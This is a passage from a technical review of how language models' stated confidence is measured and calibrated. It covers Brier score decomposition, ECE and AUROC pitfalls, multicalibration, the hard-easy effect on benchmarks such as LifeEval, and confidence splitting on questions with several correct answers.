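The score equals calibration error minus resolution plus base-rate uncertainty. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the same two-step derivation, and Siegert credits the three-part result to Murphy (1973). *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends it to every strictly proper score. Resolution improves a model's score when the model gives different confidences to groups of answers that differ in accuracy, whatever those confidences are.

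| Confidence on easy / hard questions | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 70% / 50% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 90% / 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

A constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy A has a Brier score of A(1 − A). Siegert calls a forecast useful only if it beats this benchmark, which requires its resolution to exceed its calibration error. Miscalibration at a single probability can be enough to make a forecast fail this test. In Siegert's artificial example, an event has a true probability of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55, each equally often. The forecaster reports the correct probability except when it is 0.55, when it reports 1. Its calibration error is 0.034 and its resolution is 0.029, so it scores slightly worse than a constant forecast of 30%.

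In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) used the decomposition to re-examine a method for recalibrating image classifiers. An earlier paper had ranked the method best by a form of ECE. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the method cut the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.063 to 0.009 (with scores multiplied by 100), but it also reduced resolution. The total Brier score rose from 0.78 to 1.83. The share of wrong classifications more than doubled, from 4.9% to 11.0%, so a researcher who looked only at calibration error would have chosen a less accurate classifier.

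The Brier score measures more than calibration, so a model with a lower (better) score may still be less well calibrated. The 70/50 model, for example, has a lower Brier score than the 60/60 model but more calibration error by the definition above. Estimating the score's components separately requires binning continuous confidences, and Siegert notes that the usual estimates are biased.

### Sets with different accuracies

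Brier scores from different difficulty levels are hard to compare because they include base-rate uncertainty, A(1 − A), where A is the model's accuracy on the question set. This term is 0.09 when accuracy is 90% or 10%, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. A model that gives 50% confidence on every question and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gives 60% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right is underconfident by 30 points, yet it has a better score, 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. It helps to compare each score with A(1 − A) for the same question set. The first model's score equals this benchmark, while the second's is twice its benchmark of 0.09.

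ECE also changes with accuracy. If a model always reports confidence c and has accuracy a, its ECE is |a − c|, so when two overconfident models report the same confidence, the more accurate one scores better. Yang, Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with two models that are always certain. They also found a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE, with larger accuracy gains going with larger drops in ECE. The less accurate model's confidence is more misleading in such a pair, and its worse ECE reflects that, but the comparison doesn't show that the more accurate model is better at recognizing its own mistakes.

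Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose controlling for accuracy when comparing models' calibration. One of their methods compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Another gives more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers until its weighted accuracy matches the weaker model's. These controls reversed up to 53% of rankings between small and large models and up to 65% of those between models' thinking and non-thinking modes.

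Reweighting by correctness can create apparent miscalibration, just as sorting questions by correctness does. Suppose a strong model is perfectly calibrated, with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence on every question, while a weak model is right 50% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Giving the strong model's wrong answers enough weight to lower its accuracy to 50% makes it appear overconfident by 40 points, so the weak model, overconfident by 10, ranks as better calibrated. Some of the reported reversals in ranking may therefore come from the correction itself. Matching questions by a difficulty measure fixed in advance avoids this problem.

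AUROC is less sensitive to accuracy but still depends on the range of difficulty. The 90/30 model has an AUROC of 0.81 on the whole test only because it is more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. Within each difficulty level, it gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC there is 0.50. Its overall AUROC would be lower on a test with a narrower range of difficulty.

Grimbly shows how much question difficulty can affect comparisons of calibration. For seven models on a set of translated exam questions, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap didn't change when he discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy matched. It nearly disappeared when he matched accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions, because the models ranked their answers to those poorly too. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was 0.54. The models'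 ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English when he used all the English questions, but 0.09 lower when he used only the hard ones.

When Grimbly grouped questions into tenths by their difficulty in English and compared the languages within each group, between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on the difficulty measure and the weighting. The models were still less accurate in the African languages in almost every group. A question may be harder for a model in Swahili than in English, so researchers who control for difficulty need to say which language they measured it in.

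### Calibration within groups

The demand for calibration at every difficulty level has a formal version called *multicalibration*. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a standard of fairness for predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. For language models, the exact version of the condition is

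Pr(correct | confidence = p and the question is in group g) = p, for every p and every group g in a chosen collection.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a small tolerance, α, instead of requiring exact equality, and let the predictor ignore up to a fraction α of each group. They show why ordinary calibration is too weak with a more extreme version of the 60/60 model. If an event is certain for half of a population and impossible for the other half, predicting ½ for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the two halves. With the two difficulty levels as groups, only the 90/30 model is multicalibrated.

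Groups may overlap. The problem 517 − 898 could belong to groups for subtraction, three-digit numbers and negative answers, and a multicalibrated model would have to be calibrated on each of the three. To apply multicalibration to ordinary questions, researchers first have to find suitable groups. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* by clustering similar prompts and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. In a generated test, the generator's settings already define the groups.

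Zero signed overconfidence at every difficulty level is a weaker condition than multicalibration. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on each question at some level, and it assigns 100% confidence to a random half of its answers and 0% to the rest. Its mean confidence matches its accuracy, but each confidence value is 50 points from the true chance of being right. A full test of multicalibration must check each confidence value within each level, which again requires bins, with their small-sample bias.

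*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses MaxECE, the largest ECE in any group. It is 0.30, 0.20 and 0 for the three models in the example, which ranks them correctly. MaxECE is reasonably informative with two groups of 100 questions. With all 196 CalibratedMath sub-tasks, though, it would reflect whichever group had the largest combination of real miscalibration and sampling noise, so even a perfectly calibrated model could get a poor score.

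## Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

When researchers score each difficulty level separately, they often find that a model is too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Psychologists found the same pattern in people decades earlier and named it the *hard-easy effect*. In the standard experiment, people answer questions such as "Which country has the larger population, Finland or Zambia?" and say how sure they are, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) traces the effect to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. The 1977 paper reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions they got right less than about 75% of the time, and underconfident on easier sets.

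The effect is hard to establish because hard question sets usually differ from easy ones in subject, wording and format as well, any of which could change a model's confidence. Researchers also tend to call a set hard because the model did badly on it, so bad luck alone can make the model look overconfident. LifeEval, the test in which models guess ages at death, avoids both problems.

### One question at many levels of difficulty

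In a typical LifeEval question, an American man has lived to at least 25, and the model must guess how old he will be when he dies. It gives one age and its confidence that the guess is within a certain number of years (the radius) of the truth. Michael and colleagues made 808 questions by varying the person's sex, the minimum age and the radius, which could be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The subject, wording and answer format stay the same, so they can't explain a change in calibration. The radius is also stated in each question, so the model has the information that makes the question hard or easy.

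The true chance of a correct guess comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. For each sex, these give q(i), the probability that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. Someone who has already reached age a lives to age i only by surviving every year in between, which has probability

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a + 1)) × … × (1 − q(i − 1)).

The probability of dying at exactly age i is therefore S(i) × q(i). If the model guesses age k with a radius of r years, its chance of being right is

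p = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r.

An invented life table for a person who has reached 90 shows the steps.

| Age | Chance of dying at this age, once reached | Chance of reaching this age | Chance of dying at this age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 91 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 92 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 93 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a radius of one year, a guess of 91 is right if the person dies at 90, 91 or 92, which has a probability of 0.7. The best guess is 92, which has a 0.8 probability of being right, so the difficulty of the question is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A model that guesses 91 should still report 70%, because its confidence applies to the answer it gave, not the best one available.

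Michael and colleagues score each guess by this probability, so LifeEval's accuracy figures don't contain the sampling error found in ordinary benchmarks, which record only whether an answer was right or wrong. This difference matters a good deal for interpreting the results.

### What eleven models did

On the hardest questions, which had a radius of one year, the eleven models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right, so they were overconfident by 24.6 percentage points. On the easiest, which had a radius of 20 years, they reported 80.5% and the chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points.

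Michael and colleagues measured the effect in each model by fitting a straight line to overconfidence against difficulty. If a model always makes the best guess, its chance of being right is 1 − difficulty, so its overconfidence is confidence − 1 + difficulty. The slope is then 0 when confidence falls by one point for every point of added difficulty, because overconfidence stays the same. If confidence never changes, overconfidence rises one for one with difficulty and the slope is 1. A slope near 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty.

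| Model | Type | Mean chance of being right | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope | Confidences that are multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 | 90% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 | 70% |
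| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 | 100% |

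The average ECE was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models. Their average slopes were 0.168 and 0.732, respectively, so for each point of added difficulty, the reasoning models lowered their confidence by roughly 0.83 points and the chat models by roughly 0.27. The correlation between confidence and the true chance of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

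Differences in accuracy often distort comparisons of ECE, but they can't explain much here. Ten of the eleven models had a mean chance of being right between 53.0% and 54.5%, close to the 56.8% that perfect guessing would achieve. The models made similarly good guesses and differed mostly in how well they judged them. (Some may have seen the life tables in training, which could have helped.)

A model's confidence can have the wrong slope, the wrong overall level, or both. Gemini 2.5 Flash has about the same slope as o3 but is nearly 10 points too confident overall, so subtracting 10 points from every confidence would remove most of that error. Claude Haiku 3 is 27 points too confident overall. Subtracting 27 points from every confidence would correct its average but leave it far too confident on hard questions and far too cautious on easy ones.

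Michael and colleagues took the labels "reasoning" and "chat" from how companies market the models, so the labels may not reflect how the models answered. On a set of logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, which reward long working, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Gemini models got 95% or more right. The two Claude Sonnet models got 42% and 45%, not far above the other chat models. The Sonnet models may have answered without using their extended thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved more like a reasoning model than its label suggests. If the models were regrouped this way, four would have long reasoning and slopes below 0.2, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have a slope of 0.180 without long reasoning. Long reasoning therefore probably helps, but it doesn't fully explain the low slopes.

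Chat models gave a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Rounding is a poor explanation for chat models' worse calibration, because rounding to the nearest 5% changes a confidence by at most 2.5 points, and the models were off by almost 25 on the hardest questions. Models that round often also tend to report similar confidence on easy and hard questions, but a model can round and still track difficulty well. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded nine times out of ten and had an ECE of 0.040.

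The averages also suggest that the models didn't derive their confidences from a single distribution of ages at death. If ages at death followed a bell curve, the true chances of guessing within one year (9.6%) and within 20 years (92.0%) would both imply a standard deviation of about 12 years. But the models' confidences, 34.2% and 80.5%, would imply standard deviations of about 3 and 16 years. This is only a rough check, because it treats averages over many models and people as if they described one person. A model that only underestimated how much lifespans vary would be overconfident at every radius. The confidences look more like a middling number that was adjusted too little.

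### How much of the effect is an artefact?

Michael and colleagues explain the effect mainly as regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. In the example below, a model's confidence moves half as far from its average as its accuracy does.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | Confidence plus 10 points | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
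| 90% | 75% | −15 | 85% | −5 |
| 70% | 65% | −5 | 75% | +5 |
| 50% | 55% | +5 | 65% | +15 |
| 30% | 45% | +15 | 55% | +25 |

Without the extra 10 points, the model's average confidence matches its overall accuracy of 60%, but it is 15 points overconfident on the hardest set and 15 points underconfident on the easiest. Adding 10 points to its confidence on every set moves the crossover between underconfidence and overconfidence from 60% accuracy to 80%, but doesn't change the slope. The LifeEval averages follow a similar pattern. Between the one-year and 20-year radii, the chance of being right rose by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3, or 56% as much.

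Random error in the reported confidence, chance variation in measured accuracy, and ignorance of how hard the questions are could each produce this effect.

Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that the same judgments can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how researchers analyse them. Suppose a model gets three equally common kinds of question, on which its true chances of being correct are 40%, 60% and 80%. It judges each chance correctly, but random error makes its reported confidence 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half. If researchers group the answers by reported confidence, the model looks overconfident at the top of the scale, where answers reported at 100% have a true chance of 80%, and underconfident at the bottom, where answers reported at 20% have a true chance of 40%. If they group the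 answers by true chance, the average reported confidence in each group matches the true chance.

Fixing difficulty in advance therefore removes most of this problem, but errors in reported confidence still bias the average near the ends of the scale. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right, and its errors are equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low. It can report 30%, but it can't report −10%. If it reports 0% instead, its average is 15%, and it looks 5 points overconfident. On an easy question with a true chance of 90%, the same errors produce reports of 70% and 100%, which average 85%, so the model looks 5 points underconfident. Juslin and colleagues call this a scale-end effect. From almost 40,000 human responses, they estimated that this effect alone would make people about 6 points overconfident at 50% accuracy and 6 points underconfident at 100%.

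Scale-end effects are too small to account for the overconfidence on LifeEval. To average 34.2% when the true chance is 9.6%, a model making symmetrical errors of this kind would have to report 0% half the time and about 68% the other half. Claude Haiku 3, which shows the strongest effect, did not do this. Frequent reports of 0% would have created an underconfident bin, but the model's ECE matches its overall overconfidence of 27 points, which can happen only if almost none of its confidence bins were underconfident.

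Chance variation in measured accuracy can make people look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Juslin and colleagues give an example in which people have a true accuracy of 75% on every set of questions and always report 75% confidence. By luck, they score 80% on some sets and 70% on others. They then look underconfident by 5 points on the "easy" sets and overconfident by 5 points on the "hard" ones, although all the sets were equally difficult. This happens because measured accuracy is used both to classify the sets by difficulty and to calculate overconfidence.

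Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned this into a general result. Across a series of tests,

covariance(accuracy, overconfidence) = covariance(accuracy, confidence) − variance(accuracy).

The hard-easy effect appears whenever this is negative. If confidence is unrelated to the questions, the first term on the right is zero and the effect must appear. It also appears when a person's confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, because luck adds to the variance of measured accuracy without changing confidence. Merkle concluded that practically everyone will show the effect on any realistic test, so its presence doesn't indicate how good their judgment is.

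That conclusion depends on how much the tests really differ in difficulty. In Merkle's derivation, the questions for every test come from the same pool, so one test is harder than another only by chance. If the true accuracies also differ, with variance V, and sampling error adds variance E, a perfectly calibrated model will show a slope of overconfidence against measured accuracy of −E/(V + E). With 20 questions per test, accuracies near 50% and a true spread of 5 points, the slope is −0.83, so almost any model would seem to have a severe hard-easy effect. With 100 questions per test and a true spread of 25 points, it is about −0.04. Sub-tasks like those in CalibratedMath are much closer to the second case. LifeEval's scores have no sampling error, so a perfectly calibrated model would get a slope of zero, which makes slopes of 0.6 to 1.0 informative.

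If a model can't tell hard questions from easy ones, it minimizes its Brier score by reporting its average accuracy on every question. This also produces the strongest possible hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy, two researchers who studied how people estimate their own quiz scores, explain much of human overestimation and underestimation similarly: people have imperfect information about how well they did, so their estimates stay too close to what they expected beforehand. On this account, the effect is a sensible response to missing information. That justification is weaker on LifeEval, where the model only has to notice that 20 years is a much wider target than one year.

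Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence by random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The psychologists wanted to understand the judgment behind a person's stated confidence, so to them an error in reporting that judgment was a nuisance. People who use a language model have only the stated confidence, so a stated confidence of 34% misleads them when the true figure is 10%, whatever caused the error.

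When a designer sets difficulty in advance and knows the true probabilities, confidence still does not adjust enough to difficulty, and a small distortion remains at the ends of the scale. The evidence from people is weaker. When Juslin and colleagues corrected part of their data for scale-end effects and chance variation in accuracy, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared. On present evidence, the effect may be more real in chat models than in people answering trivia questions.

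### Difficulty that a model can and can't see

A model's confidence can track difficulty well on LifeEval but not on other tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slope of only 0.092 on LifeEval, but on true-or-false trivia questions in the same study it reported 99.4% confidence and got 84.9% right. o3's average confidence on four ordinary question sets stayed between 76% and 83% while its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%, and it was least confident on a set where it got 98% right. Difficulty is easier to recognize on LifeEval, where a radius of one year is an obvious warning, than on trivia, where a question with a surprising answer looks much like any other.

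Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, also report that confidence changed little across benchmarks as accuracy fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 99.9% on both school science questions and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, but its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 60.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence fell from 93.7% to 88.2%, while its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 45.9%. These figures need caution because the reported spreads of confidence for both models are impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, which means some confidences must have been misread. A third model, Kimi K2, scored 6.6% on a four-option test where guessing gives 25%, which also points to a fault in the grading.

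How hard a question is depends on the model, so one model can be overconfident and another underconfident on the same questions. On the law school logic puzzles, GPT-4o got 36% right with 86% confidence, and o3 got 97% right with 82% confidence. GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points and o3 was underconfident by 15, almost entirely because their accuracy differed.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tests whether models can identify their own weaknesses or only what tends to be hard for language models in general. Before 20 models answered each question, Moran and Whiting asked them whether they could answer it, yes or no. The questions came from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which were hard but differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered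 no.

This shared sense of difficulty matched the models' actual performance only loosely. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions that Moran and Whiting used without the accompanying Wikipedia passages, the correlation across questions was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 once they removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed or nearly all succeeded or failed. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Removing both extremes lowers almost any correlation, which explains some of the drop. Still, the drop suggests that the models recognize very easy and very hard questions but poorly judge the difficulty of those in between.

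Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. The model that is more confident about a question should do better on it. Across pairs, the rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on the olympiad problems, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation. For models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except one in mathematics, where the reasoning models had often solved the problem when they were only supposed to judge whether they could.

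The average of all the models' judgments even predicted a given model's success better than that model's own judgment did. On the same mathematics benchmark, the average predicted GPT-4o's success with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's own judgment, sampled twenty times. The average did better in six of the seven comparisons and practically tied in the other.

These results apply to forecasts that a model makes before it answers. *Confidence Comes from Experience* scored confidence in particular answers, and it did find that verbalized confidence contains information beyond shared difficulty. Attempting a question probably gives a model information about its chances that it can't get from the question alone. That would also fit the reasoning models' habit of solving the problem first.

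### Asking before the answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that models were much better calibrated on hard questions when they estimated their scores without answering the questions in the same prompt. This is the opposite of what we would expect if attempting the questions gave a model useful information about its accuracy. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o batches of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high-school, college and expert level. In one version, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it only read the questions and estimated how many it could get right, and answered them in a separate prompt.

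The table gives ECE in percentage points, first when the model had answered the questions and then when it hadn't. The models got about 90% of the biology questions right and about a third of the expert chemistry questions.

| Model | High-school biology | College biology | Expert chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0 → 10.3 | 5.0 → 17.1 | 47.2 → 22.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11.0 → 11.3 | 7.9 → 17.1 | 52.8 → 21.7 |
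| GPT-4o | 4.8 → 6.1 | 5.0 → 3.6 | 30.6 → 16.1 |

For Llama and Claude, leaving out the answers mainly lowered confidence on all questions. This helps on hard questions, where they were overconfident, but hurts on easy ones, where they were already roughly calibrated or underconfident. Their confidence still varied fairly little with accuracy. Only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty, with confidence that rose more steeply as accuracy increased. Lowering confidence overall and making it track accuracy more closely can improve ECE by the same amount on an expert test, but only the closer tracking would help a user who asks both easy and hard questions.

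Xu and colleagues' main result is a 58.4% fall in GPT-4o's average ECE compared with the usual prompt for verbalized confidence. This figure seems to come from a table that swaps GPT-4o's averages with Claude's. Based on the scores for the nine separate subjects, GPT-4o's ECE falls by 43%, from 23.2 to 13.2, and Claude's falls by 58%. The improvement is still large, but an estimate for ten questions doesn't show which answers to doubt, so it doesn't replace confidence in each answer.

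Nobody knows why the method works. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging how hard the question is, and that models then give a default confidence level. Another possibility is that models tend to support an answer they have already written. GPT-4o's results on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fit either explanation. With the usual prompt, it was 87% confident and 31% accurate. When it gave its confidence without answering first, it was 25% confident and 36% accurate. It went from being overconfident by 56 percentage points to being underconfident by 11.

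Xu and colleagues also compared the models with the people in Moore and Healy's data and found that the models' confidence varied less with difficulty. But they couldn't obtain the original quiz questions, so the people and the models took different tests. A more telling result is that the models became more confident when told to answer as an expert and less confident when told to answer as a layman, with about the same accuracy each time. At least part of a model's stated confidence seems to depend on how confident the assigned persona would sound.

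### Misleading questions and missing knowledge

Equally hard sets of questions can cause different amounts of overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 95 sets of trivia questions that researchers had chosen by hand or by some unspecified method, and 35 sets drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the world's countries. People's average confidence was 73% on both kinds, but they got 64% of the chosen questions right and 72% of the random ones. They were therefore overconfident by 9 points on the chosen questions and by 1 point on the random ones.

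The chosen questions were harder, which explains part of the difference. But when Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets on which people had the same accuracy, averaging 65%, people were still overconfident by 10 points on the chosen questions and 5 on the random ones. This is probably because question writers like surprising facts. Someone who guesses that the more famous city is the larger one will usually be right, but quizzes tend to include the cases where that rule fails. The person's confidence reflects how well the rule works in general, so it is too high for the quiz.

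Grimbly found a similar difference when comparing English with African languages. On the full set of exam questions, calibration was worse in the African languages, as the hard-easy effect would predict. When Grimbly matched accuracy by keeping only the English questions that other models most often missed, calibration was worse in English, because the models answered many of those questions confidently but wrongly.

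Plausibly, the questions most models miss in English are often misleading, like quiz questions about surprising facts. Questions in Wolof or Ewe are hard mostly because the model doesn't understand them well, which it may partly detect. If so, overconfidence depends on why a question is hard as well as on how hard it is. The comparison can't prove this, because the questions were selected using other models' errors, which the tested models are likely to share.

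In English, verbalized confidence and the probability of the answer token were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, which were harder, both were poorly calibrated, and verbalized confidence was worse (ECE of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probability). Machine-translating the questions back into English before asking them raised accuracy by 9 points, but for questions of equal difficulty in English, it closed only about a quarter of the gap in AUROC.

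Arithmetic has fewer misleading questions than trivia because a program generates the individual sums, but it can still have some. A sum with many columns that add up to 9 looks no harder than other sums of the same length, so a model that has learned to judge difficulty by length would be too confident about it.

### Results that don't fit the pattern

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 recent models on 200 private multiple-choice questions in July 2026. The questions ask for mental simulation of physical scenes, precise calculation, particular words from well-known books, or facts that the model can't possibly know, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. There are 50 of each kind, all with four options.

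The models were mostly underconfident on the unknowable questions, even though these should be the hardest and the hard-easy effect would predict overconfidence. They tended to report 25% confidence, the chance of a blind guess being right, but chose the right option considerably more often than that. Unlike a deceptive trivia question, an unknowable one is recognizably hard, and the models seem to have learned to report the chance of a blind guess in such cases. Their estimates didn't account for the possibility that some options are more plausible than others.

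Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, including the calculations, which were easy for nearly every model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on the physical scenes and the book quotations, and slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. It rarely gave a confidence between about 25%, the "I don't know" level, and 80%. The difference between these two models on a single kind of question can be larger than any general effect of difficulty.

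Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one volunteer is too few to generalize from. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. The comparison is harsh on the models, because the guesser's score is low partly due to its low accuracy. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is clearly bad, since always reporting 50% would guarantee 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

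GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was 0.121 with high effort. The initial improvement is consistent with the better slopes of reasoning models on LifeEval, though the difference between standard and high effort is small.

Godoy (2025), in *Alvorada-Bench*, reports good calibration on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Twenty models answered each question under three prompts and rated their confidence and the question's difficulty from 0 to 10. When they were most confident, they were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell. They were also less confident on questions they rated as harder.

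This is evidence that confidence carries information, but it doesn't rule out a hard-easy effect. Accuracy can fall steadily as confidence falls even if every confidence rating on hard questions is 20 points too high. The models also rated difficulty in the same response as their confidence, so the two ratings could agree without either being accurate. Because Godoy pooled twenty models whose accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%, some of the relationship could also come from stronger models being more confident than weaker ones.

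Comparing the exams would be a better test. The models averaged 86.2% on ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, and 61.4% on the entrance exam for IME, a military engineering institute. A well-calibrated model's average confidence would fall as much as its accuracy from the first exam to the second, but Godoy doesn't report confidence separately for each exam.

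## Questions with several correct answers

In the hard-easy effect, a model's confidence rises as questions get easier, but by less than its accuracy does. When a question has several correct answers, some measures of confidence fall even as accuracy rises.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about headache drugs. Suppose a model answers each question 20 times and is right 18 times. For "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?", all 18 correct samples give acetaminophen. Consistency-based confidence in that answer is 18/20, or 0.9, which matches the model's accuracy. For "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?", six of the correct samples give acetaminophen and twelve give ibuprofen. Confidence is then 0.3 for acetaminophen and 0.6 for ibuprofen, although both answers are correct and the model's accuracy is still 0.9.

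An answer would also get 0.3 if six of the 20 samples agreed on it and the other 14 were wrong. A user who sees only the score can't tell these two cases apart.

### How the probability splits

Suppose a question has *N* correct answers and a model is equally likely to give each one. If its total probability of answering correctly is *a*, each correct answer has probability *a*/*N*, while accuracy stays at *a*.

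| Correct answers | Accuracy | Confidence in each answer | Underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 2 | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
| 4 | 90% | 22.5% | 67.5 points |
| 6 | 90% | 15% | 75 points |

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which compares confidence methods on questions with different sources of uncertainty, gives 1/*N* as the confidence that a model that is always right would have in each of *N* correct answers. Real models rarely divide their probability evenly, so the most probable answer loses less confidence than in the table and the others lose more.

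Even a model that knows more has to split its probability between correct answers. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) points out that the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. If two tokens each begin a correct answer, both deserve a confidence near 1, but they can't both have a probability near 1. Training also causes this split, because a model that sees a question with different correct answers learns to spread its probability over them. The resulting probabilities may accurately describe how likely the model is to give each answer, but a user wants to know how likely an answer is to be right.

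The split harms any method that reads confidence from the model's choice among answers, including entropy. If the two wrong samples in each headache question agree, the entropy is 0.33 for the Tylenol question and 0.90 for the other. Wang and colleagues convert entropy *H* to confidence using e^−H, which gives confidences of 0.72 and 0.41.

Having several correct answers also makes the answer logit less reliable, even though this measure needs only one answer. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model that names one winner must choose between "Martin" and "Frederick" for its first token. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of this first token in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and found that it rose from 1.22 on questions with one correct answer to 1.68 on questions with six.

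Normalizing for length partly hides the drop in confidence when a model splits its probability among several correct answers. Suppose each name has four tokens, the first has a probability of 0.5, and the other three are certain once the model has chosen the first. The full name has a probability of 0.5, but the geometric mean over its tokens is 0.84. A two-digit prime may be a single token, so there is nothing to average and the answer logit reflects the full split.

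Separate true-or-false judgements are less affected, because Perl and Reines no longer have to share the probability. The model can give "True" a probability of 0.95 for both.

### Twelve thousand questions with one to six answers

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions that each have 1, 2, 4 or 6 correct answers. It has 500 questions for each number of answers in each of six subjects: awards, political offices, regions, types of number, rivers and languages. Each question asks the model to name one thing that meets a condition, and the researchers loosen the condition to increase the number of correct answers. They might ask for a winner of an award in one year, then widen the range of years until it includes exactly four winners. For rivers and languages, they include up to three in one question, such as asking for a country that any of three rivers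 flows through.

The lists of correct answers have to be complete, or the grader will mark a correct but unlisted answer as wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only subjects that Wikidata, a public database, seemed to cover fully, such as awards with one winner every year and no gaps in the record. Human reviewers then checked the facts and filled in missing entries.

The researchers tested nine models from four families with fifteen confidence methods. For methods that need samples, they drew 20 per question. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which gives mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for questions with one correct answer and for questions with six.

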